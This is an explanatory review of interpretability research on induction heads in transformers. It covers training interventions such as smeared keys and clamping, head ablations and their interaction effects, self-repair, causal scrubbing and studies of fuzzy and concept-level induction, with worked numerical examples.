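The other weakness is that induction heads might help different mechanisms form. *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning* (2023) suggests that they may provide a scaffold for more complex in-context computations. Suppose induction heads supply half of the gain in a two-layer model, and mechanisms that build on them supply the rest. Smeared keys would then make both halves appear earlier, and the curve would look much as it would if induction heads supplied all of the gain. This is less of a problem for the one-layer result, since a one-layer model has no later attention heads to build on the induction heads.

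### Why the evidence is weak for large models

Olsson and colleagues rated this evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones, both for the claim that induction heads contribute to in-context learning and for the claim that they account for most of it. The change makes less difference in a larger model, which already has many layers to build the circuit in. The team called induction heads the "minimal mechanism" for greatly increased in-context learning, but a mechanism that is enough to produce the jump in a one-layer model may not be the only one that a 40-layer model uses. The experiment also doesn't show that a model keeps using the same mechanism after the jump.

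A more direct test would be to train a large model with smeared keys and see whether the whole improvement moved. If other kinds of composition contributed a lot and didn't depend on induction heads, part of the improvement should still happen at the original time. The test would need more frequent snapshots than the team had for its large models.

The work on shifted keys and values reports better performance or faster learning in pretrained models with 2.9 billion and 19 billion parameters, which shows that training at this scale is feasible. Easier induction may therefore help even models with many layers. But a general performance gain doesn't show how much in-context learning comes from induction, and shifted values may also help with other things.

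### Clamping parts of the circuit

Smeared keys supply one part of the induction circuit from the start of training. In *What needs to go right for an induction head*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) used a similar method, which they called clamping, for several parts of the circuit. They held chosen activations, the numbers a component computes as the model runs, at ideal values throughout training and let the rest of the model learn as usual.

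Their task used images of handwritten characters. Each sequence contained two characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again, which the model had to label. The labels were random in every sequence, so the model had to use the context rather than memorize them. The model had two layers without MLPs, eight heads per layer and vectors of only 64 numbers. For a while it split its prediction between the two labels in the sequence and was right half the time. Then induction heads formed and its accuracy rose to 99.99 percent.

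Singh and colleagues explain the sudden jump with a toy model in which three vectors have to combine into the right product. A version with single numbers shows the idea. If the target is 1, the loss is

loss = ½ × (1 − abc)²

and the slope that pushes a upward is (1 − abc) × bc. When all three numbers are 0.1, this is about 0.01, so a barely changes. When b and c are already 1, it is 0.9, and a grows quickly and smoothly. Each part is of little use until the others work, which produces a long plateau followed by a sudden improvement.

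The team then looked for parts of the real circuit that the model learned smoothly once everything else was in place. They identified three:

- the first-layer step, which attends to the previous token and copies it forward
- the match between query and key in the second layer
- the copying of the label to the output

Supplying the whole first-layer step moved the jump from about 200,000 training iterations to 75,000. When the team supplied the match as well, leaving only copying to learn, the loss fell smoothly with no jump. Copying could also delay the circuit, although researchers had often assumed it was easy. More labels postponed the jump by slowing copying, and more characters postponed it by slowing matching.

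This helps explain why smeared keys make the transition happen earlier, since they leave less of the circuit to develop at the same time. It also shows that the interacting parts of one circuit can produce a sudden jump without a general breakthrough such as learning composition. But any other circuit with several interdependent parts could develop just as suddenly, so the sharpness of the phase change is not specific evidence for induction.

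Clamping can have side effects. When Singh and colleagues forced every first-layer head to attend to the previous token, learning became much slower, perhaps because some of those heads had been helping with copying. A more basic limit is that the task rewards only looking up a label in the context. The experiment identifies what drives induction heads to form, but it can't show how in-context learning is divided between them and other mechanisms in a model trained on ordinary text.

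### The order in which the parts develop

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, the 2025 study of a minimal transformer, gives a mathematical account of how the same three parts develop. The model receives N pairs of items and labels, followed by one of the items, and has to produce its label. The study proves that the parts emerge in a fixed order:

1. **Copying.** Untrained attention spreads over the whole context and returns an average, in which the right label has a weight of roughly 1/N. Outputting this average is better than outputting nothing, so copying develops first, in a time proportional to N.
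2. **Matching.** The second head can now reduce the loss by attending to the right label. But the untrained first head attaches only a faint trace of each item to its label, again of order 1/N. The resulting training signal is of order 1/N², and matching takes a time proportional to N².
3. **Previous-token attention.** Once the other two parts work, there is a strong signal for the first head to attend to the previous token, and this last part develops quickly.

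With long contexts, doubling the number of pairs should therefore make the induction head take about four times as long to form. The second step also suggests that smeared keys might help because they give a head information about the previous token directly, so it doesn't have to rely on the weak signal from an untrained first layer.

In language models, the effect of context length seems to run the other way. According to the formula from Aoyama and colleagues, doubling the context size makes induction heads form after about 35 percent fewer updates. The two results may be compatible, because context length means something different in each. In the minimal task, each sequence provides a single prediction to learn from, and a longer context only adds wrong answers. A longer passage of text provides more predictions to learn from, one at every token, and more repetitions to exploit. The 2025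 study also suggests that the clustering of repeated words in natural language may shorten the effective context.

The proof of these times depends on the strong assumptions that all the weights start at zero, only three quantities can change, the items are perfectly distinct, and the right answer is always in the last pair. The proof explains why the parts of the circuit might develop in sequence, but it can't predict when induction heads will form in a language model.

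### What evidence from training adds

Barez and colleagues use smeared keys as an example of causal evidence that a trained model can't provide. Removing an induction head from a trained model shows whether the model depends on it at that point, but not whether the head's formation caused in-context learning to develop. Changing whether or when the head can form tests this directly.

Singh and colleagues similarly argue that even ablating heads in every snapshot shows only how a component's importance changes alongside the model's performance, not whether the component's development drives the rest of the learning. In the toy model, measurements on snapshots suggested that one part developed suddenly, but clamping the other two parts showed that it develops smoothly on its own.

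Interventions during training can also reveal roles of attention heads that are hard to see in the trained model. In the character task, removing the strongest induction head after training left accuracy at around 98 percent, because weaker heads compensated. Training models with only one working head in the second layer showed that the extra heads sped up learning but were unnecessary for the final performance.

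Timing can also separate mechanisms that coexist in a finished model. In two models trained on the same dataset, Xu found that the induction circuit reached its final size after 20 to 23 billion tokens. Attention sinks reached their halfway point only after 264 billion tokens in one model and 419 billion in the other, so the two developments can't be a single event.

The main limitation is that what causes an ability to appear may not be what sustains it, so an explanation that holds at one point in training may fail at another. Barez and colleagues point out that some induction heads later turn into function-vector heads. In some synthetic tasks, in-context learning appears and then fades as the model comes to rely on associations stored in its weights.

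The effect of an intervention can also depend on its timing. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025), giving more weight to tokens that induction can predict sped up the formation of induction heads at some stages of training, but delayed or prevented it at earlier ones. An experiment that intervenes at only one stage could therefore lead to wrong conclusions about what induction heads need to form.

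Training experiments also take a lot of compute at scale, since each one requires training a model at least as far as the transition. Singh and colleagues estimate that clamping uses about three times as much compute per iteration as taking measurements on existing snapshots, although it could use less overall if the clamped model learns fast enough. They ran their experiments on a laptop, where a standard training run took about seven minutes.

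## Removing heads from small models, and what MLP layers change

Olsson and colleagues considered ablations by far their strongest evidence. They removed each attention head in their small models, one at a time. In the models without MLP layers, induction heads accounted for almost all of the token-loss difference. The models with MLP layers gave similar results, but the team called them only suggestive, because MLP layers complicate the relationship between a head's contribution and the effect of removing it.

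### How the team removed heads

For each removal, the team ran the model twice on 10,000 texts of 512 tokens. The first run recorded where every head attended. In the second run, they replaced one head's output with zeros and forced all heads to attend exactly where they had in the first. Later heads could no longer pass on the removed head's output, but they still read from the same positions.

Freezing the attention affects how much of the effect is attributed to each part of the induction circuit. A previous-token head matters mainly because the induction head uses its record to find the right position. With attention frozen, the induction head attends to that position even when the previous-token head is removed, so nearly all the effect is attributed to the induction head and the circuit isn't counted twice. But this also narrows the finding. The experiment shows that induction heads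 perform the last step in nearly all of these models' in-context learning, but it doesn't measure the contribution of the heads that determine where they attend.

The team also recorded how the loss on each of 10,000 tokens changed during the phase change and when they removed a head, then measured how closely the two patterns matched. Removing an induction head was like undoing the phase change. This is stronger evidence than a fall in the token-loss difference alone, because the removal has to affect the right tokens in the right direction.

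In the models without MLP layers, induction heads kept their dominant role from the start of the phase change to the end of training. This largely rules out another mechanism taking over in these models while the score stays flat, at least within the 10 billion tokens of training.

The team couldn't explain some exceptions. In the six-layer model without MLP layers, a head that was not an induction head developed in the second half of training, and removing it also had an effect similar to undoing the phase change. In the six-layer model with MLP layers, removing one of the induction heads changed the token-loss difference in the opposite direction from removing the others.

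The total of more than 50,000 removals is less broad than it sounds. The twelve main small models have only 504 heads between them, but the team repeated the removals on 200 snapshots of each model. Doing the same for the large models would have been very expensive. By the team's estimate, the number of heads grows roughly as N^0.33, where N is the number of parameters, and the cost of testing each head grows as N, so

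cost of removing every head once ∝ N^1.33

Going from 13 million to 13 billion parameters would then multiply the computation needed to test every head by about 10,000. For the 2022 models the factor is nearer 50,000, because the number of heads rises from 32 to 1,600. This is a reason not to test every head, especially on every snapshot. But removing a few of the strongest induction heads from one finished model takes far less computation, and later researchers did this in larger models.

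### Why contributions nearly add up without MLP layers

In a model without MLP layers, the logits are almost a simple sum:

logits = direct term + contribution of head 1 + contribution of head 2 + …

The direct term depends only on the current token, so all of the in-context learning has to come from the heads. With attention frozen, each head's effect is linear, and removing a head subtracts every term that contains it.

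The sum is not quite exact, because a normalization step rescales the result and some terms pass through two heads in turn, so removing either head removes them. These two-head terms had little effect in the two-layer model in which induction heads were first described.

The heads' effects on loss also don't add up, even when their effects on the logits do. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.10 without two heads, and each head raises its logit by 2. The probability is 0.45 with one head and 0.86 with both, so the loss falls from 2.30 nats to 0.80 and then to 0.15. Removing either head from the full model raises the loss by only 0.64 nats, but removing both raises it by 2.15. The two single effects sum to 60 percent of the joint effect. Single removals can therefore understate the importance of similar heads even in the simplest models.

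### Two heads and one MLP unit

An MLP layer can make the single effects much more misleading. Each of the layer's many units applies a nonlinear function to its input. A common one is max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

Suppose heads A and B each write 1 when they find useful information in the context, and 0 when they are removed. Two different units could read their outputs:

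- **Either head is enough.** The unit computes max(0, 1 − A − B) and lowers the correct token's logit when it is active. One head is enough to keep it at zero.
- **Both heads are necessary.** The unit computes max(0, A + B − 1) and raises the correct token's logit when it is active. It stays at zero unless both heads write 1.

Suppose the model's token-loss difference is 0.40 nats when the unit is in its helpful state and 0.10 otherwise.

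| Heads left in the model | Difference if either is enough | Difference if both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| A only | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| B only | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The two heads are jointly responsible for 0.30 nats, whether either one is enough or both are necessary. If either is enough, removing one at a time has no effect, so the individual effects add up to 0 percent of the total. If both are necessary, removing either one loses the full 0.30 nats, so the individual effects add up to 200 percent.

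The discrepancy is called the interaction between the heads:

interaction = effect of removing both − effect of removing A − effect of removing B

It is +0.30 nats in the first case, −0.30 in the second and zero when contributions simply add up. Larger groups also have interactions among three or more heads. Accounting for every combination of just 12 heads takes 4,095 terms, so researchers can't compute every term for a large model.

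*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines a real case similar to the first one. In GPT-2 small, three name-mover heads help complete the sentence about John, Mary and the drink. The right name's logit normally exceeds the wrong one's by 2.57. Removing all three heads lowers this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times the damage expected from the individual effects.

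### What "accounts for the majority" could mean

These interactions make it unclear what it means for induction heads to account for most in-context learning. Suppose that A in the example is an induction head and B is a head of another type. The share of the 0.30 nats credited to A depends on the method:

| Method | If either is enough | If both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Remove A alone | 0% | 100% |
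| Keep A and remove B | 100% | 0% |
| Shapley value of A | 50% | 50% |

Removing induction heads tests whether a model needs them for in-context learning, while keeping them and removing other components tests whether they can produce it without those components. A researcher could reasonably use either test to decide whether induction heads account for most in-context learning, and the two could give opposite answers for the same model.

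The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is a compromise. It adds the components to the model in every possible order and averages the improvement that each one brings. For two heads,

Shapley value of A = ½ × (gain from adding A first) + ½ × (gain from adding A after B)

If either head is enough, A contributes 0.30 nats when added first and nothing when added second. If both are necessary, it contributes nothing when added first and 0.30 nats when added second. Its average contribution is 0.15 nats in both cases. Shapley values always add up to the total, so they define "majority" precisely, but they don't distinguish a redundant head from an indispensable one.

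These shares also depend on which components are included. When both heads are necessary, the MLP unit is too, so if it counts as a third component, each of the three gets a third of the credit. If A and B were both induction heads, the share credited to induction heads would fall from 100 to 67 percent, although the model hadn't changed. With many components, the exact calculation also becomes impractical, and researchers have to sample the possible combinations.

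Another option is to remove all the induction heads together. If A and B are both induction heads, this gives 100 percent in both cases, which avoids the worst errors of single removals. But the result is still not a share of a fixed total. When both heads are necessary, removing the MLP unit also eliminates the whole 0.30 nats, so the induction heads and the MLP unit would each account for 100 percent.

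Keeping only the heads in question has a similar problem, since they may fail without components that do little by themselves. This test can also miss backups. Gong and colleagues kept only selected heads in GPT-2 small and compared how losing the name-movers affected this reduced model and the full one. The effects differed by 0.47 when the reduced model had only the main circuit, and by 0.24 when it also had eight backup heads that their method had identified.

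In a model without MLP layers, these methods should give broadly similar results, because the contributions to the logits are nearly additive. This makes the 2022 result for those models easier to interpret. In a model with MLP layers, a percentage means little unless the researcher says which components they removed and which they kept.

### Damage from an unfamiliar input

Removing a head can also do damage unrelated to the information it carried. Suppose a head adds 3 to an MLP unit's input on every text, and the unit needs an input above 3 to become active. The head's output to the unit carries no information about the particular text, but setting it to zero can keep the unit from becoming active. Olsson and colleagues raised this possibility as one reason to doubt the results of removing heads in models with MLP layers.

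The choice of replacement can greatly affect the measured damage. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson distinguish between deleting a component's information and disrupting the rest of the model with an unsuitable replacement. To minimize the disruption, they searched for the constant output that did the least damage. Like zero, this constant carries no information about the text. For the median component on the name task in GPT-2 small, it did 11 percent as much damage as zero and 33 percent as much as the component's average output.

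Most of the damage from setting a typical component to zero therefore did not come from lost information. The 2022 effects were not necessarily nine times too large, because both percentages come from one task in one model with MLP layers, and the ratio may be quite different for an important induction head. The token-loss difference also excludes some of this damage, since equal damage at the 50th and 500th tokens cancels out.

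### Compensation by the rest of the model

Other effects, such as layer normalization, make a removed head look less important than it was. Layer normalization rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Suppose two heads add perpendicular vectors of lengths 3 and 4 to an otherwise empty stream. The stream then has length 5, and after rescaling, the heads contribute 3/5 and 4/5 to the correct token's logit, for a total of 1.4. Without the first head, the stream has length 4, so the second head contributes 4/4, or 1.0. Removing the first head therefore lowers the logit by only 0.4, although that head was contributing 0.6.

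Rushing and Nanda (2024) estimated in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that this rescaling makes up for about 30 percent of a removed head's direct effect, on average across many layers. The figure is rough because the compensation varied greatly from token to token, and because they limited each value to between 0 and 100 percent, which discards cases where rescaling made the damage worse.

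Later layers can also compensate when earlier ones are removed. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed attention layers from a language model and found that a later attention layer then had a much larger effect on the output. The model had been trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so it had not learned to compensate from such disruptions.

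More recent work disagrees about what this compensation is. Gong and colleagues describe backups that are mostly dormant until the main heads fail. When they removed the name-movers, the backup heads' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they also held the backups at their original outputs, the margin between the names fell by a further 0.57, so the change in the backups had been limiting the damage. The backups kept about 80 percent of their growth in importance when the team held normalization's rescaling fixed, so rescaling was not the main reason for that growth.

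Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much apparent compensation is the release of an opposing force that was there all along. They studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether statements are true. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect. The team varied these neurons' signal gradually instead of simply removing it, and found that the contributions of many later components followed a straight line:

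contribution = baseline + slope × strength of the signal

The signal's strength is 1 in the intact model and 0 when it no longer distinguishes true from false statements. A component with a baseline of 0.1 and a slope of −0.3, for example, contributes −0.2 when the strength is 1 and +0.1 when it is 0. Its contribution rises only because it has stopped opposing the signal, although it appears to be compensating for the signal's loss. Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were negative.

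The distinction affects how to interpret the result of removing a head. Suppose a head contributes 1.0 to the output and a later component subtracts 0.3 in response. Removing the head lowers the output by 0.7, which is its net effect in the intact model. If instead a dormant backup supplies 0.7 once the head is gone, the output falls by only 0.3, even though the head contributed the full 1.0 in the intact model.

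Both mechanisms may exist. Ahmad and colleagues also tested GPT-2 small on the name task, where seven of the ten heads they could test followed the straight-line rule, all with negative slopes. But their main evidence comes from a single true-or-false task, and they say it is unclear how far it extends to others. Normalization explained at most 4.5 percent of the compensation they examined. This doesn't directly contradict the earlier 30 percent, because they mostly swapped a neuron's value for its value on an opposite statement. Unlike deleting a head, that need not shrink the stream.

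These effects are a smaller problem for the 2022 models without MLP layers. The team had frozen the heads' attention, so later heads couldn't compensate for a missing head by attending elsewhere, though normalization could still hide part of its contribution. Freezing attention helped less in the models with MLP layers, because the MLP units could also respond to the missing head.

### Removals that raise the score

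Removing most of the other heads from the small models without MLP layers increased the token-loss difference. This measure compares two losses, so it can indicate better in-context learning even when both losses get worse.

Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0 nats at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th. Removing a head that helps with ordinary grammar might raise these losses to 3.4 and 2.9. The token-loss difference rises from 0.4 to 0.5 nats, even though the model predicts worse at both points. Olsson and colleagues suggested that some tokens can be predicted either from general knowledge of language or from the context, so when a removal damages the general knowledge, the context can improve predictions more.

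These heads have a negative share of the token-loss difference, so the other heads' shares can add up to more than 100 percent. "Almost all" therefore can't mean a fraction of a fixed total. Reporting the loss at both positions would show whether removing a head affected the model's use of context or its predictions in general.

### An induction head against an MLP layer

The eight models in *Reading Without a Reader*, all with MLP layers, show how hard it is to interpret the effect of removing a single head. The study removed each model's strongest induction head and measured how much its copying score fell. It compared this drop with the effects of removing 24 random heads and of removing the whole MLP layer at the same depth. The z-score in the table is how many standard deviations the induction head's effect was above the average for random heads.

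| Model | Damage from removing the head | Damage from removing the MLP layer | z-score of the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 0.10 | 0.26 | −0.1 |
| GPT-2 | −0.06 | 0.12 | −1.5 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| OPT-125M | 0.47 | 0.14 | 9.6 |
| OPT-350M | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Pythia-70M | 1.41 | 2.16 | 0.9 |
| Pythia-160M | 1.65 | 0.65 | 4.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.09 | −0.27 | 2.1 |

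The results are more mixed than the paper suggests when it describes the MLP layer's effect as comparable to the head's or larger. Removing the MLP layer did more damage in five of the eight models. Removing the head did more in the other three, which are also the only models where the head's effect was statistically significant. The paper's example of a larger MLP effect is Pythia-70M, where the head's effect could not be distinguished from that of random heads. The significant results are only just significant, since a comparison with 24 random heads can't give a p-value below 0.04. The study also didn't correct for testing eight models.

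The comparison is also uneven because the MLP layer in Pythia-70M has about 16 times as many parameters as a single head, so it isn't surprising that removing it can do more damage. The MLP layer works on each position separately, so the damage doesn't show that it finds the earlier text. It may process information that the attention heads have retrieved, or removing it may disrupt the later layers.

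The weak results for GPT-2 are more informative. Its strongest induction head has a prefix-matching score of 0.935, yet removing it slightly improved the copying score. The most likely explanation is that other heads can do the same work, as backup heads do in the name task. Gong and colleagues found some support for this kind of redundancy among induction heads in eight models outside the GPT-2 family. Each model's next-strongest induction heads also helped explain how it responded to losing the main ones.

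Removing the top head eliminated only about 12 percent of the copying score in Pythia-70M, and a smaller proportion in every other model. These figures understate how much induction contributes to copying, the task that defines it, because when only one head is removed at a time, other heads can replace it.

Comparing the models was also inconclusive. The rank correlation between a model's top prefix-matching score and its gain from context was 0.57 (p = 0.139). With only eight models, it would have had to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant. The top scores fell within a narrow range, which left little variation to relate to in-context learning. A model's top score also doesn't show how many other induction heads the model has.

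## Whether induction heads do only induction

Removing a head removes everything the head does. If an induction head also translates words, the damage from removing it includes the loss of both functions, so it would be a mistake to attribute all of it to induction. Olsson and colleagues found that some heads that copy random sequences also handle more abstract patterns. They made this overlap part of their case because it makes it more plausible that induction heads explain a large part of in-context learning.

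### Three heads in a large model

Their examples came from the 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. The copying score in the table reflects how much a head raises the logit of the token it attends to.

| Head | Layer | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 21 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 7 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Pattern matching | 8 (26 in the paper's text) | 0.69 | 0.94 |

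The literal copying head behaves as the textbook account predicts. In the Harry Potter paragraph, it promotes "Dursley" and "a small son" by attending to earlier instances of each.

The team tested the translation head on a sentence about a temple, written in English, French and German. As the model processes a later version, the head attends to the word in an earlier version whose meaning should come next, skipping forward or back where the word order differs. It doesn't always raise the correct word's logit directly, which fits its low copying score. The team guessed that later layers have to process its output.

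For the pattern-matching head, the team wrote lines such as "June lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", each with a month or a color, then an animal or a fruit, then a number set by the combination of categories. At the colon after "January bird", the head attends mainly to the line with "April fish", which is also a month and an animal, rather than to the line with "grey bird", which repeats the word "bird". Across a range of similar problems, about 65 percent of the head's attention from the colons went to the correct positions. If all four combinations are equally common, that figure would be about 25 percent for a head that spread its attention evenly over the earlier numbers, and about 50 percent for one that used only the first or only the second word. The head therefore seems to combine the two words, but imperfectly.

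Olsson and colleagues rated this argument as evidence only of plausibility. They called the examples anecdotal, and three heads are too few to establish how common such abilities are among induction heads. They also didn't remove these heads, so it is unknown how much the model relied on them, even for translation.

It is also unclear how much of the abstract work the heads do themselves. Olsson and colleagues suggested that a head might run a general matching algorithm that reduces to copying when the text repeats exactly. Alternatively, earlier layers might do much of the translation by giving an English word and its French equivalent similar representations, so that the head only has to match and copy.

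### One name for a mechanism and a behavior

Elhage and colleagues described induction heads as a two-head mechanism in a two-layer model, whereas Olsson and colleagues defined them by their behavior on random tokens. *Some common confusion about induction heads*, an essay informed by six months of research at Redwood Research, argues that readers often confuse the two. Having learned the mechanism from the small model, they read that induction heads may account for most in-context learning and conclude that the same mechanism explains it in large models. But the claim about in-context learning concerns heads identified by their behavior, and a head can show that behavior without using the two-head mechanism.

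Random tokens may also hide a head's usual role, because repetition is the only pattern it can use in them. The essay suggests that some heads with complicated roles fall back on induction when nothing else works.

In GPT-2 small, for example, researchers studying the task about John, Mary and the drink labeled some heads as induction heads and others as name-movers. Two heads of each type are in the top 10 percent of the model's heads for both copying and prefix matching, but the two types have different functions in the task. The induction heads' output passes through intermediate heads to the name-movers. If someone removed the top-scoring heads and attributed all the damage to the loss of induction, they would be including the effect of removing name-movers.

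Induction scores can also miss relevant heads. In a comment below the essay, its author described replacing the distant part of a head's input text with unrelated text and measuring how much the model's loss rose. Some heads in GPT-2 small depended heavily on the distant text but had low induction scores. It was unclear what those heads were doing.

### How causal scrubbing tests an explanation

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced a way to test whether a proposed mechanism explains what a model does. The method replaces everything that the explanation treats as irrelevant and checks whether the model still performs well:

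1. **State the hypothesis.** The researcher specifies which information each part of the model uses.
2. **Separate the paths.** The researcher rewrites the model's computation so that each path from the text to the output has its own copy of the input. This changes nothing while all the copies are identical.
3. **Swap the inputs.** Every path that supposedly doesn't matter gets a different, randomly chosen text. If a component supposedly represents only one feature of the text, its output can come from any text that shares the feature.
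4. **Measure the loss.** If the hypothesis is right, the loss should barely change.

Swapping in real text carries less risk of damage from an unfamiliar input than setting a component to zero or to its average. The component's output loses its connection to the correct answer but keeps its normal range and variation.

The team applied this to a two-layer model without MLP layers. It had eight heads per layer, including two induction heads in the second. The team measured the loss only after tokens for which induction is often helpful, although it did not have to be right in each case. The loss was 0.160 in the intact model and 0.213 when the induction heads received unrelated text. The gap of 0.053 is what these heads contribute on such tokens, and the team scored each hypothesis by how much of it remained:

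loss recovered = (0.213 − loss under the hypothesis) / 0.053

In the textbook account, an induction head's values, which carry the information it copies, come only from the original encoding of the token at the attended position. Its keys come only from the previous-token head, and its queries come only from the original encoding of the current token. Testing these claims separately recovered 90 percent of the loss for values, 79 percent for keys and 51 percent for queries. When all three were tested together, only 35 percent was recovered, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194.

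### Refining the textbook account

The team then added to the account step by step:

| What the induction heads may use | Values | Keys | Queries | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook inputs only | 90% | 79% | 51% | 35% |
| The same tokens, also through other first-layer heads | 97% | 86% | 76% | 62% |
| The last three tokens for keys and queries | 97% | 91% | 87% | 76% |
| Four first-layer heads left intact for keys and queries | 97% | 97% | 98% | 91% |
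| Three of those heads idealized, for queries only | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

**Other first-layer heads (62 percent).** Many first-layer heads attend partly to the current token, which changes its representation in a predictable way. Induction heads probably learn to use the changed representation. The team gave it to them, but fixed the first-layer attention so that it did not depend on the particular text.

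**Three tokens (76 percent).** The next version let the heads compare the current token and the two before it with the corresponding tokens at earlier positions. For example, after "D" and "urs", an induction head can look for an earlier "D" followed by "urs", which is stronger evidence for "ley" than "urs" alone.

Three first-layer heads often attend to every copy of the current token. When that token is "Democratic", for example, one of them attends to all earlier instances of "Democratic". Averaging over many texts hides this, because the copies are in different places each time. The team therefore let these three heads and the previous-token head run normally. This recovered 91 percent of the loss, the most of any version, but it explained less because it left open what the four heads were doing.

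**Idealized heads (86 percent).** In the first layer, attending to another copy of a token retrieves the same information as attending to the token itself. The team therefore treated the three heads as if they attended only to the current token, and otherwise returned to the three-token version. This version was more specific but recovered slightly less. Allowing for cases where the previous-token head attends elsewhere, such as after quotation marks or "a", raised the figure to 89 percent.

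The joint figures are low partly because errors in the three inputs compound. In every row, the joint figure is within 1.5 percentage points of the product of the other three. For the textbook account, 0.90 × 0.79 × 0.51 is about 0.36.

The textbook account seems to be more wrong about how information reaches the induction heads than about what they do with it. The rise from 35 to 62 percent came from letting information reach the heads through more of the first layer, while they could still compare only the current token with the token before each earlier position. Matching on more tokens then added 14 points. These gains might have been different if the team had made the changes in another order.

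### Why the percentage is not a fraction

The measure can fall below 0 or rise above 100 percent, so the 35 percent figure isn't the portion of the heads' work that is really induction. If swapping an input happened to remove something harmful and the loss fell to 0.155, the hypothesis would recover 109 percent. If the swaps gave the model misleading information and the loss rose to 0.220, it would recover −13 percent.

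The recovered loss was also lower when the team measured it on all tokens instead of only those where induction tends to help. The 0.053 covers only what these two heads contribute, so the 35 percent isn't induction's share of in-context learning. That figure is compatible with the finding that induction heads account for nearly all of the token-loss difference in small models without MLP layers.

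In a later comment, one of the method's developers admitted misjudging how to interpret these percentages, writing "I don't really know what those numbers mean." The developer added that figures this low make the explanations at best partially correct. A high figure would not prove an explanation right, because the method can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. A hypothesis can also score too high if it leaves out components that suppress induction, since those components only do harm on texts where induction gives the right answer.

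*Some common confusion about induction heads* calls the textbook account probably the best short description of induction heads, meaning that no other single path for each input would recover more of the loss. But its author was unsure whether the account is mostly true with details missing or describes only a small part of what the heads do.

### Replacing the attention pattern

Adam Scherlis, also at Redwood Research, tested the textbook account differently in a comment published with the 2022 paper. He replaced a head's attention scores with an idealized version and compared the resulting loss with the loss after removing the head. In two-layer models without MLP layers, making the previous-token head attend exactly to the previous token recovered 99 percent of the loss increase caused by removing the head.

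For the induction head, Scherlis used a simple rule that attends to the first token of the text and to any token that followed an earlier copy of the current one. The rule recovered about 65 percent. Adding matches on two consecutive tokens recovered another 10 percent.

These figures are higher than the 35 percent from causal scrubbing, but the two tests measure different things. Scherlis specified where the head attends and left the information it copies untouched. Causal scrubbing restricted the sources of the values, keys and queries at once. An induction head could attend to nearly the right places while getting its information through several routes, and it would then do well on Scherlis's test and badly on causal scrubbing.

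In both tests, matching more than one token helped. In Scherlis's test, about a quarter of the difference remained after adding the longer matches. Some of it may come from looser matching, since he also found that the head's copying was partly fuzzy, extending to tokens with similar meanings. Both studies come from the same organization and used very small models, so they are limited evidence about induction heads in general.

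### Matching rhymes, relatives and translations

There is now better evidence that heads in large models match on meaning or sound. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found that induction heads in the early layers of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 often copy literally, while those in the middle layers match more loosely. Some match words across languages, and others match opposites, kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", or the first items of two lists.

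When a line of poetry ends in "gleam" and an earlier line ended in "dream", one head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" and makes another line break more likely. To see why, the team broke down the head's attention score and output into contributions from features, which are interpretable patterns in the model's internal activity. The match depended on the "ee" sound at the end of a line, but the copying step was the same as in literal induction.

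This supports the idea that a head can perform abstract tasks by applying the ordinary induction mechanism to abstract representations from earlier layers. However, the detailed analysis covers one example from one head, and Luger and colleagues didn't measure how much such heads contribute to in-context learning. They note that the induction score does not measure fuzzy induction because it counts only exact token matches.

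Some heads do several unrelated things. Earlier work identified a head in the same model (not an induction head) that helps track the length of a line. It attends from one line break to the previous one, but it also connects the two parts of a year (the model splits 1776 into "1" and "776") and the parts of long words. A label based on one task can therefore miss most of what a head does.

### Separate heads for tokens and concepts

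The three examples from 2022 suggested that the same heads perform both literal and abstract induction. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied four open models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters and found that mostly different heads perform the two functions.

Their test uses words that a model splits into several tokens, such as "waxwing" ("w", "ax" and "wing"). A head that copies one token at a time should help the model predict "w". A head that copies the whole word should also help with "ax", the token after that. The team tested each head as follows:

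1. Run the model on a prompt containing random tokens followed by "waxwing", and then the same random tokens again. Save the head's output at the last random token, just before "waxwing" should reappear.
2. Run the model on a second prompt in which the first half contains unrelated tokens, so there is no earlier "waxwing" to copy.
3. Insert the saved output at the same position in the second prompt. Measure how much it raises the probability of "ax" once the model has processed "w".

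To find token induction heads, the team used random tokens instead of words and measured the effect on the next token. The top heads on the two tests overlapped little, and heads' scores on the two tests were not correlated. Before copying a word such as "windowpane", token induction heads attend to its first token, while concept induction heads attend to its last, where models tend to store the meaning of a whole word.

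Feucht and colleagues then replaced the top heads' outputs with their averages. The model had to continue a list of ten words, which could mean copying them exactly or giving their translations, synonyms or antonyms. In Llama-2-7B, the results were:

| Heads removed | Copying nonsense | Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Copying English words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token induction heads | fails | largely intact | largely intact |
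| Concept induction heads | largely intact | much worse | largely intact |

Removing 32 token induction heads made the model paraphrase sentences that it would otherwise have copied. For example, it changed "My comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines". In the other three models, removing concept heads also did more damage to tasks based on meaning, but the results of removing token heads were less clear in Pythia.

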